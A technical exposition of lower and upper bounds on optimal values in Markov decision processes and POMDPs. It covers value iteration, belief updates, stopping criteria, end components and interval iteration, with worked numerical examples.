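# Lower and Upper Bounds on the Optimal Value of Markov Decision Processes and POMDPs

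## Markov decision processes, partial observation and the optimal value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that a decision-maker can influence but not fully control. At each step the decision-maker picks an action, and the system then moves at random to its next state, with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see the state and must rely on observations that give incomplete information about it. Engineers use MDPs to analyse network protocols and machines with noisy sensors. Textbook examples of POMDPs include a robot that cannot tell one corridor from another and a doctor who must choose between tests and treatments before the diagnosis is certain.

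Every such model has an optimal value, which is the best expected result that any way of acting can achieve, such as the highest probability of ever reaching a goal. Software usually approximates this value because exact arithmetic on a large MDP can be slow, and no algorithm can find the value in general for POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps. An approximation is most useful when it comes with a lower bound, which is provably at most the optimal value, and an upper bound, which is provably at least the optimal value.

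### Policies and what they earn

An MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions, with at least one action available in every state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for each available action these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler, is a rule that picks the next action based on what the decision-maker has observed so far. In an MDP, the rule may use the whole history of states and actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state.

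Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain and the process is a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance alone and in which every event has a definite probability. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, gives a five-state example. At the start, a player can go straight to a state called bottom or try the top route, which leads to a state called top with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the player at the start. From top, the player gets to the goal with probability 0.8 and slips to bottom with probability 0.2. At bottom, the player can go back to the start or gamble, which ends in the goal or in a dead end with probability 1/2 each. Under the policy "top route, and back to the start from bottom", the path start, start, top, goal has probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

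With two choices at each of two states, there are four memoryless policies to compare. The comparison depends on the objective.

Reachability is the probability of ever visiting a set of target states, with no step limit. The policy just described reaches the goal with probability 1, because a slip only delays it. Taking the top route but gambling at bottom gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Going straight to bottom and gambling gives 0.5, and going to bottom and back forever gives 0.

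Expected total reward adds up a reward, or a cost, over all steps and averages over paths. If each step costs 1 until the player reaches the goal or the dead end, the policy that always reaches the goal has an expected cost of 14. This objective needs a convention for paths that never reach the target. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) treats both common conventions, which assign such a path either an infinite total or the total it has accumulated. Under the second convention, the policy with the lowest expected cost in the example is to run to bottom and gamble, at a cost of 2. Under the first, that policy has infinite expected cost, and the minimum is 14.

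Discounted reward multiplies a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give an equivalent reading: the process breaks off with probability 1 − γ at each step, and rewards count in full until it does. Most work in planning and reinforcement learning uses this objective, while verification mostly does without it. Giving the player a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, and discounting at γ = 0.9, changes the ranking:

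| At the start | At bottom | Probability of reaching the goal | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | Go back | 1 | 0.369 |
| Top route | Gamble | 0.9 | 0.379 |
| Straight to bottom | Gamble | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Straight to bottom | Go back | 0 | 0 |

The best discounted policy fails half the time, although another policy never fails, so discounting can lead to the wrong policy when the question is about reachability. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) proves that the discounted optimum is strictly below the reachability value in all but trivial cases, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. A discounted value is therefore a lower bound on the reachability value, but an upper bound on the discounted value need not be an upper bound on the reachability value. For example, 0.405 is a correct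 upper bound for the last column of the table but is far too low for the column beside it.

### The Bellman operator and the optimal value

Nobody wants to list all policies of a large model. The usual alternative is to work with one estimate per state and improve it locally. For maximal reachability, the Bellman operator B takes an estimate x(s) between 0 and 1 for every state s and returns a new one:

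(Bx)(s) = 1 if s is a target state, and otherwise

(Bx)(s) = max over available actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summing over all successors s′.

For each action, the update averages the old estimates of the successor states, then keeps the value of the best action. In the example, the estimates begin at 1 for the goal and 0 elsewhere. The first application raises top to 0.8 and bottom to 0.5. The second raises the start to 0.5, because going to bottom is the best action under the current estimates. After that, the top route is better at the start, and the estimate there rises through 0.54 and 0.576 towards 1. After k applications, each state's estimate is the highest probability of reaching the goal from that state within k steps. Repeating this update is called value iteration.

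The true values are a fixed point of B, which means the update leaves them unchanged, but they need not be the only one. Chatterjee and colleagues recall the standard result that the reachability values are the *least* fixed point, and stress that the estimate "1 everywhere" is always a fixed point too. In the five-state example, the dead end's only successor is itself, so the update leaves any estimate there unchanged, whether it is 1 or 0.3. Repeated updates may therefore fail to bring an upper bound down to the true value.

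Discounting removes this problem. The dead end's value must then satisfy x = γx, so x = 0. More generally, the discounted operator is a contraction, meaning that when it is applied to two different estimates, the largest difference between them shrinks to at most γ times its size. It therefore has only one fixed point. Contraction also implies that if no estimate changed by more than ε in the last round, every estimate is within γε/(1 − γ) of the optimum. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) states this bound for beliefs as well as for ordinary states. The bound is undefined at γ = 1, where the denominator is zero. With γ = 0.95 and a last change of 0.001, the error is at most 0.019.

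The optimal value is defined as a supremum over policies, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds. For reachability in a finite MDP, this supremum is a maximum because, as Hartmanns and colleagues explain, some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal and a finite model has only finitely many such policies.

The same ideas apply to minimisation, where the optimal value is an infimum, such as the lowest achievable probability of a crash, but the roles of the lower and upper bounds swap. The value of any policy is a lower bound on the maximum, since the best policy does at least as well, and an *upper* bound on the minimum. In the example, the policy worth 0.9 shows that the maximum is at least 0.9 and that the minimum is at most 0.9 (the minimum is in fact 0). From here on, "optimal" means maximal unless minimisation is specified.

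### Beliefs in place of states

A POMDP is an MDP with a finite set of observations. The probability of seeing observation o after action a leads to state s′ is O(s′, a, o). Model checkers often use a simpler form in which each state has one fixed observation. States with the same observation must then offer the same actions, because otherwise the available actions would distinguish them.

A policy for a POMDP may use only the past actions and observations. Reacting to the latest observation alone is usually a poor idea, since a robot that did so would behave identically in every corridor that looks the same. What the robot needs from its history is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

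b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a), summing over all states s.

The denominator is the probability of the observation, and it makes the new belief add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a four-cell corridor whose third cell is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal, but the other cells look alike. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays put if it would hit an end wall. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal cells, moves east and does not see the goal.

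| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |

For the middle row, cell 2 receives 0.9 × 0.333 from cell 1. Cell 1 receives 0.1 × 0.333 from itself, because a failed move there runs into the wall, and the same amount from cell 2. The observation then rules out cell 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.667, gives the last row. A second move east followed by the same observation gives (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736).

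The belief holds everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so it can serve as the state of a fully observable model, the belief MDP. Each action leads from a belief to one successor belief per possible observation, with the probability of that observation, and its reward is the average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. Ho and colleagues also express reachability in terms of reward by adding an action that gives a reward of 1, once, if the system is in a target state, so that the undiscounted total reward equals the probability of reaching the target. The belief MDP has the same optimal value as the POMDP. However, even a POMDP with two states has a continuum of beliefs, and although a given starting belief leads to only countably many of them, that is often still infinitely many.

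Hiding the state can never raise the optimal value, but it does not always lower it. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, show both cases with a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. If the players cannot see the trees, their best winning probability is 0.631, the same as with full observation, because they can count what they have picked. If someone steals a random amount of fruit before the game, the optimal value is 0.66574 with full observation and 0.65986 without it. For the second value, the model checker Storm returns lower and upper bounds [L, U] that agree to all five printed digits, which is unusually tight for a POMDP.

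### Convexity on the belief line

The set of beliefs is infinite, but finitely many vectors can describe the best t-step value at every belief. A fixed t-step plan specifies the first action and what to do after each possible observation. The plan earns an expected amount α(s) from hidden state s, and the list of these amounts, one per hidden state, is called an alpha-vector. From a belief b, the plan earns the average Σ b(s) · α(s), which is linear in b. The best t-step value at a belief is the maximum over all plans, and there are finitely many plans, so the t-step value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. It is therefore piecewise linear and convex, a result that Hauskrecht credits to Sondik and Smallwood in the early 1970s.

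The number of possible plans is finite for a fixed number of steps, but it can be large. With two actions and two observations, a five-step plan must specify an action at 31 points, which gives about 2.1 billion plans. Most of these are worse than some other plan at every belief, so algorithms can drop them. With no step limit, the optimal value function is still convex but may not consist of finitely many linear pieces.

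When there are two hidden states, left and right, the belief is a single number p, the probability of right, and the value function is a curve over p from 0 to 1. Suppose there are three plans. The first earns 1 in left and 0 in right, so it is worth 1 − p. The second earns 0 in left and 1 in right, so it is worth p. The third earns 0.6 in either state. The value function is the largest of these three values at each p, so it falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.6 at p = 0.4, stays flat until p = 0.6 and climbs back to 1 at p = 1.

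Convexity means that a straight line between two points of this curve never passes below the curve. At p = 0.5 the line between the two ends has height 1, and the curve has height 0.6. The gap of 0.4 is what the decision-maker would gain from learning the hidden state before choosing a plan. Kaelbling and colleagues offer the same intuition, that someone who is very unsure of the state cannot choose actions well and tends to earn less. This is only a tendency, because if one hidden state is much better than the other, the whole curve tilts and its lowest point may be at an end. Every plan gives a lower bound, a line that lies on or below the curve. A line joining two known values gives an upper bound, since it lies on or above the curve between them.

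### A value that no policy attains

In a finite MDP, some policy always attains the optimal reachability value, but in a POMDP there may be no such policy, as an example with three states shows. A system is not ready, ready or finished, and it starts as not ready. The first two states produce the same observation. Waiting makes an unready system ready with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing, and a ready system stays ready. Acting finishes the process and gives a reward of 1 if the system was ready and 0 if it was not. The objective is the expected total reward, without discounting.

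After n rounds of waiting, the system is still not ready with probability (1/2)^n, so waiting n times and then acting earns 1 − (1/2)^n. This is 0 for acting at once, 0.5 after one wait and about 0.999 after ten, and it rises towards 1 with each wait. Because waiting reveals nothing, a deterministic policy can only fix n in advance or never act. All of these policies earn less than 1, and so does any random mixture of them. The optimal value is therefore 1, but no policy attains it. If the decision-maker could see the state, the optimal value would still be 1, and waiting until the system was ready before acting would attain it.

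A discount factor of γ = 0.9 would remove the difficulty by changing the problem. Each wait then reduces the value of later rewards, so waiting three times is optimal and the optimal value drops to about 0.638.

In the undiscounted belief MDP, the optimal value is 1 at every belief that can arise before acting. Acting after n waits gives slightly less than 1, while waiting leads to another belief whose optimal value is 1, so waiting always has the higher value in the Bellman update. A policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal value therefore never acts and earns 0.

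## What a lower bound proves, what an upper bound proves, and why both must be tight

In the waiting example, the policy that waits ten times and then acts proves that the optimal value is at least 0.999. The reward is at most 1 and comes at most once, so no policy can earn more than 1. This upper bound doesn't require evaluating a policy. The optimal value therefore lies in [0.999, 1].

One policy is enough to prove a lower bound on a maximum, because the maximum is at least as high as the value that policy earns. Some lower bounds come without a policy (0 is a lower bound on every probability), but the useful ones mostly have one attached. An upper bound is a claim about every policy, including those with enormous memories, so examples cannot prove it. Even if a million policies each earn less than 0.7, another might earn 0.9. In *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, Krale,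 Koops and colleagues (2025) give this need to reason about all policies as the reason POMDP solvers often struggle to find reasonably tight upper bounds. The usual approach is to solve an easier problem whose optimum is at least as high, for instance one in which the decision-maker can see the hidden state.

### When the policy belongs to an adversary

A policy can represent a plan, but it can also represent whatever the designer of a system does not control, such as the order in which messages arrive or the moves of an attacker. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, separate two problems on this basis. Verification means checking whether a property holds under all policies, and synthesis means finding one policy that makes it hold. For a robot on a small grid, checking whether it reaches the goal within 10 steps with probability at least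 0.8 under every policy is a verification problem, while finding the policy most likely to reach the goal without entering a hazard is a synthesis problem.

The difference matters most when the value is a probability of failure, because the same kind of evidence can then support opposite conclusions.

| Who picks the actions | Optimal value | What one policy proves | What the opposite bound proves |
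|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Highest probability of success | Lower bound: this much success is achievable | Upper bound: no controller does better |
| Designer | Lowest probability of failure | Upper bound: a controller can keep failures this rare | Lower bound: no controller makes them rarer |
| Adversary | Highest probability of failure | Lower bound: an attack this damaging exists | Upper bound: no attack does more damage |

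In the last row, the safety guarantee is the upper bound, which no single policy can supply. If an engineer computes the failure probability under a thousand attacks and none exceeds 0.02, the largest of those values is only a lower bound on the worst case, because an untested attack may have a much higher failure probability.

### Testing a requirement

Suppose a system's probability of failure must be at most 0.05 whatever an adversary does, and an algorithm returns an interval for the highest probability of failure.

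| Interval | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| [0.01, 0.04] | Proved | Even the worst policy fails with probability at most 0.04 |
| [0.06, 0.20] | Refuted | The worst case is at least 0.06, so some policy breaks the limit |
| [0.01, 0.20] | Undecided | The worst case may lie on either side of 0.05 |

If the designer picks the actions, the intervals enclose the lowest probability of failure. The verdicts stay the same, but the upper bound of 0.04 now usually comes with a controller that is ready to use. The lower bound of 0.06 means that no controller can meet the requirement, so the designer has to change the system or relax the limit. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* uses the same three-way test for POMDPs, and refines the approximation and tries again when the result is undecided.

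The third interval does not prove that the test failed. Its upper bound of 0.20 is four times the limit, but a coarse method can produce a high upper bound, and the true worst case may be 0.01.

The error a bound can have and still settle whether V ≤ c depends on the distance between the optimal value V and the limit c. An upper bound proves the requirement if it exceeds V by no more than c − V, and a lower bound refutes it if it falls short of V by less than V − c. With a limit of c = 0.05 and V = 0.001, an upper bound of 0.05 is fifty times V and still proves the requirement. If V is 0.049, the upper bound can be off by only 0.001. If V is exactly 0.05, only an exact upper bound settles the question, and refinement may never end.

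In a POMDP, there may be no policy that attains the optimal value. The infimum of the failure probability over all controllers can therefore equal the designer's limit of 0.05 even though every controller fails more often than that.

### Soundness, tightness, convergence and detectable accuracy

Whether more computing time will narrow an interval such as [0.01, 0.20] depends on the method that produced it. Four relevant properties are easy to confuse. A method is sound if the optimal value always lies between its reported bounds. A bound is tight if it is close to the optimal value. A method converges if, given enough time, its results come as close to the optimal value as the user wants. It has detectable accuracy if the user can tell, when it stops, how far off the result may be.

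The interval [0, 1] is sound for every probability but uninformative, because it rules nothing out. A guessing game from Krale and colleagues gives a less trivial example of sound but loose bounds. A player starts in one of two states with equal probability and never receives a useful observation. A correct guess of the state earns 1, a wrong guess earns 0, and either ends the game. The player may also wait, in which case the state switches with probability 0.2. Waiting gives the player no information, so the best policy is to guess at once, for a value of 0.5. An upper bound that assumes the state becomes visible after the first step equals the discount factor γ, because the player could then wait once and guess correctly. With γ = 0.95, this bound is 0.95, and a widely used refinement lowers it to 0.76. Both bounds are sound, but neither is tight, since both are well above the optimal value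 of 0.5.

Plain value iteration, as software has long used it, has the opposite profile. It stops when the estimates hardly change any more and reports the last one. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that on most case studies the reported number is in fact within the error the user asked for. So someone who reads the result as "this value, give or take ε" has a narrow interval that is usually right, but the stopping rule does not guarantee it. (Discounting can also produce narrow intervals that are false for an undiscounted question.)

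The same algorithm also shows that an estimate can converge without the user being able to tell how close it is to the limit. In the five-state example, an estimate of 0.576 for the start state could be approaching either 0.6 or 1. This caused difficulty in a software competition whose 2019 edition required a relative error of at most one in a thousand. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, the report on the 2020 edition by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes what happened. The organisers had published the correct answers, so each team could have looked for the laxest stopping rule that still gave an acceptable result on each benchmark, which ordinary users cannot do because they don't know the answer. The teams instead agreed on a much stricter threshold of one in a million for the change between rounds. This was fair among tools that used value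 iteration, but it put slower tools with real guarantees at a disadvantage. The 2020 edition had separate tracks for different levels of guarantee. The strictest required exact fractions, while one called "often ε-correct" accepted algorithms that sometimes miss the required precision.

A guarantee also helps little if it requires too many rounds to run in practice. For games in which two players choose their moves simultaneously, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) cites a number of rounds, doubly exponential in the number of states, after which the estimate from below is certain to be within ε of the value. For a sense of scale, 2^(2^n) already has 309 digits at n = 10.

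Bounds can also make accuracy detectable without converging. At the dead end of the five-state example, the Bellman operator leaves every estimate unchanged, so an interval that begins as [0, 1] stays [0, 1]. The user knows how large the error may be but cannot reduce it.

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which deals with MDPs whose transition probabilities are themselves uncertain, has a definition that brings most of this together. An anytime algorithm with a stopping criterion keeps two estimates for every state such that

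- in every round i, Lᵢ ≤ V ≤ Uᵢ, and
- as i grows, Uᵢ − Lᵢ tends to 0.

The first condition is soundness and the second is convergence. Together they let a user check the accuracy reached so far, since the error after round i is at most Uᵢ − Lᵢ, and they guarantee that the method eventually stops for any ε > 0. They do not limit how long that takes. The POMDP method of Norman and colleagues approximates the belief space by a finite grid. Its upper bounds on maximal reachability probabilities converge in the limit, but nobody can calculate in advance how fine the grid must be for a given error, and a slightly finer grid can give worse bounds. A user can at least keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound from all the runs, because a sound bound remains valid even if a later run gives a worse one.

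### How much a policy can lose

Suppose a policy earns J, and J is at least L. The optimal value V is at most U. Then

V − J ≤ U − L.

If a controller succeeds with probability at least 0.82, and the upper bound on the success probability of any controller is 0.87, then the controller is within 0.05 of optimal, even if nobody knows the optimal controller. The true loss is often smaller, because the controller may succeed with probability above 0.82 and the optimum may be below 0.87.

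Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, call this loss the regret of a policy and base their algorithm on the inequality. The algorithm tightens both bounds until the gap at the starting belief is at most ε, then returns a policy whose regret there is at most ε. In a variant without a fixed ε, the user can stop the algorithm at any time, and the current policy's regret there is at most the gap at that moment. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2023) has a comparable result for planners that simplify the set of observations to save time. These planners can calculate during planning how far a policy's simplified value may be from its true value.

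The inequality applies only if the policy actually earns L, and a policy derived from a bound may not. In the guessing game with γ = 0.95, the upper bound is 0.95 for waiting and 0.5 for guessing. A player who always takes the action with the higher bound waits, learns nothing, faces the same two numbers and so waits forever. This player earns 0, even though the bound is valid.

In a discounted problem, a policy can look one step ahead and use either bound to value what comes next. Hauskrecht proves that if the two bounds differ by at most ε at every belief, this policy loses at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 that is 21ε, so a gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.21. Smith and Simmons avoid the factor of 21 by returning the policy associated with the lower bound, which they prove earns at least that bound at every belief.

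### Ranking designs and actions

Two intervals can also show which of two designs is better. If the lower bound for design A exceeds the upper bound for design B, then the best policy for A beats every policy for B.

Norman and colleagues use lower and upper bounds to test whether a wireless network can increase its expected reward by leaving a time slot empty while packets are waiting. The network sends packets to three users. Each packet has a priority and a deadline, and the scheduler cannot see which channels are working. The highest expected reward lies in [36.322, 36.324] with idling allowed and in [36.316, 36.318] without it. The intervals do not overlap, so idling helps, by at least 0.004 and at most 0.008.

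A scheduler that is allowed to idle can always choose not to, so it is clear without computation that the option cannot lower the optimal value. The intervals show that the option strictly raises it, by roughly 0.01% to 0.02% of the reward. The bounds had to be very tight to detect such a small difference. Comparing only the two lower bounds would not have been enough, since a higher lower bound may just mean that the search went better on one of the models.

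Loose bounds are enough when the actions' values differ widely. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, apply the same test to the actions available at the current belief. Suppose the bounds are [4, 9] for turning left, [1, 3.5] for turning right and [2, 3.9] for stopping. Turning left is best because its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of the other two, even though its own value is uncertain by 5. Their planner computes bounds with less computation by simplifying parts of the search tree. It ignores observations there to get the lower bound and assumes the state is observed there to get the upper bound. It restores some of the original detail and recomputes the bounds only if the intervals of the leading actions overlap.

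### Does anyone need both sides?

Someone who wants to know the optimal value V to within ε needs both a lower bound L and an upper bound U. The gap U − L is the sum of the two errors, (V − L) + (U − V), so it is small only if both bounds are tight. If one bound is exact and the other is far from V, the user cannot tell which one is exact.

The case for two tight bounds is weaker for a yes-or-no question. When the limit is far from the value, one rough bound on the correct side is enough, as in the example of 0.001 against 0.05, and the other bound is not needed. But the correct side depends on whether the requirement holds, which nobody knows before the calculation. If the requirement fails, an engineer who computes only upper bounds on the worst case will never learn that it does. For example, if the true value is 0.08, the engineer may see upper bounds of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.09 and keep refining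 the model.

A user who just wants a good policy may not need an upper bound. A lower bound with a policy attached already guarantees a result, and as Hauskrecht points out, that can be all a controller needs. If the requirement is a success rate of 0.9, a policy that achieves 0.93 is good enough. Upper bounds also take a lot of computation. Smith and Simmons list their upper-bound updates as a weakness of their own algorithm, because the updates add major overhead that is worthwhile only on the larger problems they tried. According to Krale and colleagues, many of the methods that can handle the largest POMDPs give a statistical lower bound on their policy's value but typically no upper bound on the optimal value.

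Such a user mainly loses the ability to tell when to stop. Norman and colleagues give a small example in which a robot starts at a random place in a maze of 14 locations, sees only the walls around it and tries to reach a target in as few moves as possible. Because the objective is a minimum, the policy gives the upper bound and the grid gives the lower bound.

| Grid points | Lower bound | Upper bound (expected moves under the policy) | Largest possible loss |
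|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4.3846 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 | 0.4359 |
| 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 | 0.4231 |
| 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 | 0.2369 |
| 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 | 0 |

The first policy does not always reach the target, so its expectation is infinite. The second is already optimal to four decimal places, so the last three runs did not noticeably improve on it. From the upper bounds alone, a user could not tell whether the search had finished or was stuck on a mediocre policy, because either could produce the same number four times in a row. Only the last lower bound shows that the search had finished.

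Whether that knowledge is worth the computing time depends on the stakes. For a robot in a maze, a possible loss of 0.44 moves is negligible. Krale and colleagues mention medical treatment, infrastructure maintenance and flight paths as cases where people need to know that they could not reasonably have done better. The second bound also matters when the best policy so far is not good enough. If the limit on failures is 0.05 and the best controller fails with probability 0.08, a lower bound of 0.06 shows that no controller can meet the limit, so further search is pointless and the system itself has to be changed.

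Researchers who need only one bound still need the other to judge how tight theirs is. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) presents methods for computing lower bounds and measures their tightness by comparing them with upper bounds from a different algorithm. Most differed from the upper bounds by less than 10%. A lower bound's true error is at most this difference, and may be smaller because the upper bound may also be off. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from each bound.

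## Why value iteration needs a second side

Value iteration gives only one of the two bounds. For maximal reachability, its estimates rise towards the optimal value and never exceed it, so they are a sound lower bound whenever the program stops, but it is hard to decide when to stop.

Value iteration usually stops once two successive estimates differ by less than a small number ε at every state. This rule is still the default for MDPs in PRISM, one of the most widely used model checkers. According to its manual page *Solution methods and options*, PRISM measures the change relative to the size of the estimates, with ε = 10⁻⁶, and reports an error if the estimates do not meet this test within 10,000 updates.

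### A chain that hardly moves

Take a Markov chain with a middle state, a goal and a failure state. From the middle, the system stays put with probability 0.998 and moves to the goal or to failure with probability 0.001 each. The two exits are equally likely, so the probability of ever reaching the goal is 0.5. Value iteration computes

xₙ₊₁ = 0.998 · xₙ + 0.001, starting from x₀ = 0.

The first two results are 0.001 and 0.001998. With ε = 0.001, the rule stops the iteration after two steps because the second change, 0.000998, is smaller than ε. The program reports a probability of about 0.002, which is about 1/250 of the true value.

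After n steps the error is 0.5 · 0.998ⁿ and the last change was 0.001 · 0.998ⁿ⁻¹, so the error is always 499 times the last change. Someone who knew this could get an answer within 0.001 by setting the threshold to 0.000002. But if the probability of staying put were 0.999998, the factor would be 499,999, so no fixed threshold is safe for every model. Measuring the change relative to the estimate, as PRISM does, helps a little. With ε = 0.001, the relative rule stops after 550 steps at about 0.334, which is still a third too low.

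With discounting, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a corresponding stopping rule: if one more update changes no estimate by more than ε(1 − γ), then every estimate is within ε of the optimum. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.00005, and value iteration meets it after at most 199 updates if the first update changes no estimate by more than 1. This limit does not depend on the size of the model or on whether it has a state that the system hardly ever leaves. Without discounting, γ = 1 and the threshold would be 0.

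The same thing happens in less contrived settings than the 0.998 chain. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) uses a chain that moves from the start one step left or right, each with probability 1/2. After that, the system moves one step further out with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. It wins if it gets ten steps out on the left and loses if it gets ten steps out on the right. By symmetry, the winning probability is 0.5. With ε = 0.001, PRISM reported convergence under both stopping rules, returning 0.000977 after 10 iterations under the absolute rule and 0.198 after 780 iterations under the relative one.

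Lowering the threshold ε does not solve the problem. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, describe a five-state MDP with a maximal probability of 0.75, for which both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 at ε = 10⁻⁶. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497. The error was still about 30,000 times the threshold, and a user who did not already know the true value could not have detected it.

### Iterating from above

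The remedy is to run a second value iteration that starts too high. Every probability is at most 1, so the middle state can safely start at 1. The failure state must start at 0, because otherwise its estimate would stay at 1 forever, like that of the dead end in the five-state example. A quick graph search finds all states that cannot reach the goal. The second sequence follows the same equation as the first, but falls towards 0.5 while the first rises.

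| Steps | Last change from below | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000998 | 0.0020 | 0.9980 | 0.9960 |
| 100 | 0.000820 | 0.0907 | 0.9093 | 0.8186 |
| 1,000 | 0.000135 | 0.4325 | 0.5675 | 0.1351 |
| 3,451 | 0.000001 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 | 0.0010 |

The gap after n steps is 0.998ⁿ, so it takes about 3,450 steps to bring it below 0.001. That is many steps for a three-state chain, but the user can now see at step 2 that the bounds are still about 0.996 apart. A user who wants only a single number can stop earlier, at a gap of 2ε, and report the midpoint, which is within ε of the true value.

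The lower bound is the probability of having reached the goal within n steps, and the upper bound is the probability of not having failed within n steps. The gap between them is the probability that the system has neither reached the goal nor failed, which on this chain means it has stayed in the middle for all n steps.

### Where the upper bound gets stuck

On this chain, the probability that the outcome is still undecided shrinks at every step. In an MDP, a policy may be able to keep the outcome undecided forever, so the upper bound may not decrease at all.

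Suppose a game has two rooms, A and B. From A the player can only walk to B. From B the player can walk back to A or take an exit that wins with probability 0.4 and loses otherwise. The exit is the only way to win, so the optimal value is 0.4 in both rooms. Value iteration from below reaches 0.4 for B after one update and for A after two. Value iteration from above starts both rooms at 1. Each update sets A to B's value of 1, and sets B to the larger of 0.4 and A's value of 1. The upper bounds therefore never change, and the interval stays at [0.4, 1] even though its lower end is already exact.

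The two rooms' estimates can keep each other too high. If both rooms have the same estimate v, the update returns v for A and max(v, 0.4) for B, so every common value from 0.4 to 1 is a fixed point. Iteration from below converges to the correct value, 0.4, but iteration from above stops at 1.

The two rooms, with the two actions of walking between them, form an end component. In general, an end component is a set of states together with some of their actions such that

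- none of these actions can lead out of the set, and
- these actions are enough to get from every state in the set to every other.

A policy that uses only these actions stays inside forever. The middle state of the 0.998 chain does not qualify, because its only action leaves with probability 0.002. That state slows the convergence of the bounds but does not prevent it.

If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, so maximal end components never overlap. A program can find them in polynomial time without using the size of the probabilities. It splits the model into parts whose states can all reach one another, deletes every action that might leave its part, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

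For maximal reachability, the solution is to merge each maximal end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. For the two rooms, this gives one state with one action, which wins with probability 0.4. The first update lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.4 and raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.4, so the bounds meet and the computation ends. If A had its own exit that won with probability 0.3, the merged state would have both exits and the update would pick the better one. Merging does not change the optimal value, because a player anywhere inside the component can reach the best exit with probability 1, and the number of steps doesn't matter when only the final outcome counts.

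Model checkers have long simplified models before iterating by finding all states whose value is exactly 0 or exactly 1. That isn't enough here, since the value of the rooms is neither. Haddad and Monmege give a similar example and point out that an earlier reference work on model checking contains a false theorem on this point.

End components also cause problems in games where two players choose their moves simultaneously, and they are harder to deal with there because optimal strategies need not exist. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* describes two failed attempts at a two-sided stopping rule for these games. One could return "upper bounds" below the true value, and the other failed to converge when there were end components. Faster variants of the method are also affected. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*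 (2025) shows one of them stuck at an upper bound of 1 on a single looping state whose true value is 1/2.

### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege combine the collapse and the two sequences into an algorithm called interval iteration. For minimal probabilities, the algorithm needs different preprocessing, because a minimising player benefits from staying inside an end component. In the two rooms, such a player can walk back and forth forever, so the minimal probability of winning is 0. Collapsing the rooms as before would remove that option and leave only the exit, so the computed minimum would be 0.4. The same problem arises in the five-state example, where the action straight to bottom and the action back to the start form an end component. The minimal probability of reaching the goal is 0 because the player can stay in it forever.

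The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Merge all target states into one state, "won", which the system never leaves.
2. Find the maximal end components.
3. Reduce the model. For maximal probabilities, merge the components that no action can leave into one state, "lost", and collapse each of the others into a state that keeps only its exits. For minimal probabilities, merge every end component except "won" into "lost", whether or not it has exits. (A single state with no action that is certain to stay there does not count as a component in this step.)
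4. Set the lower estimate to 1 at "won" and 0 elsewhere. Set the upper estimate to 0 at "lost" and 1 elsewhere.
5. Apply the Bellman operator to both estimates, taking the maximum or the minimum over actions as the problem requires.
6. Stop when the largest gap at any state is at most ε. Otherwise go back to step 5.

Each original state then receives the interval of the state that now contains it. In exact arithmetic, both bounds are valid at every round because the Bellman operator keeps valid bounds valid, but floating-point rounding can make them invalid.

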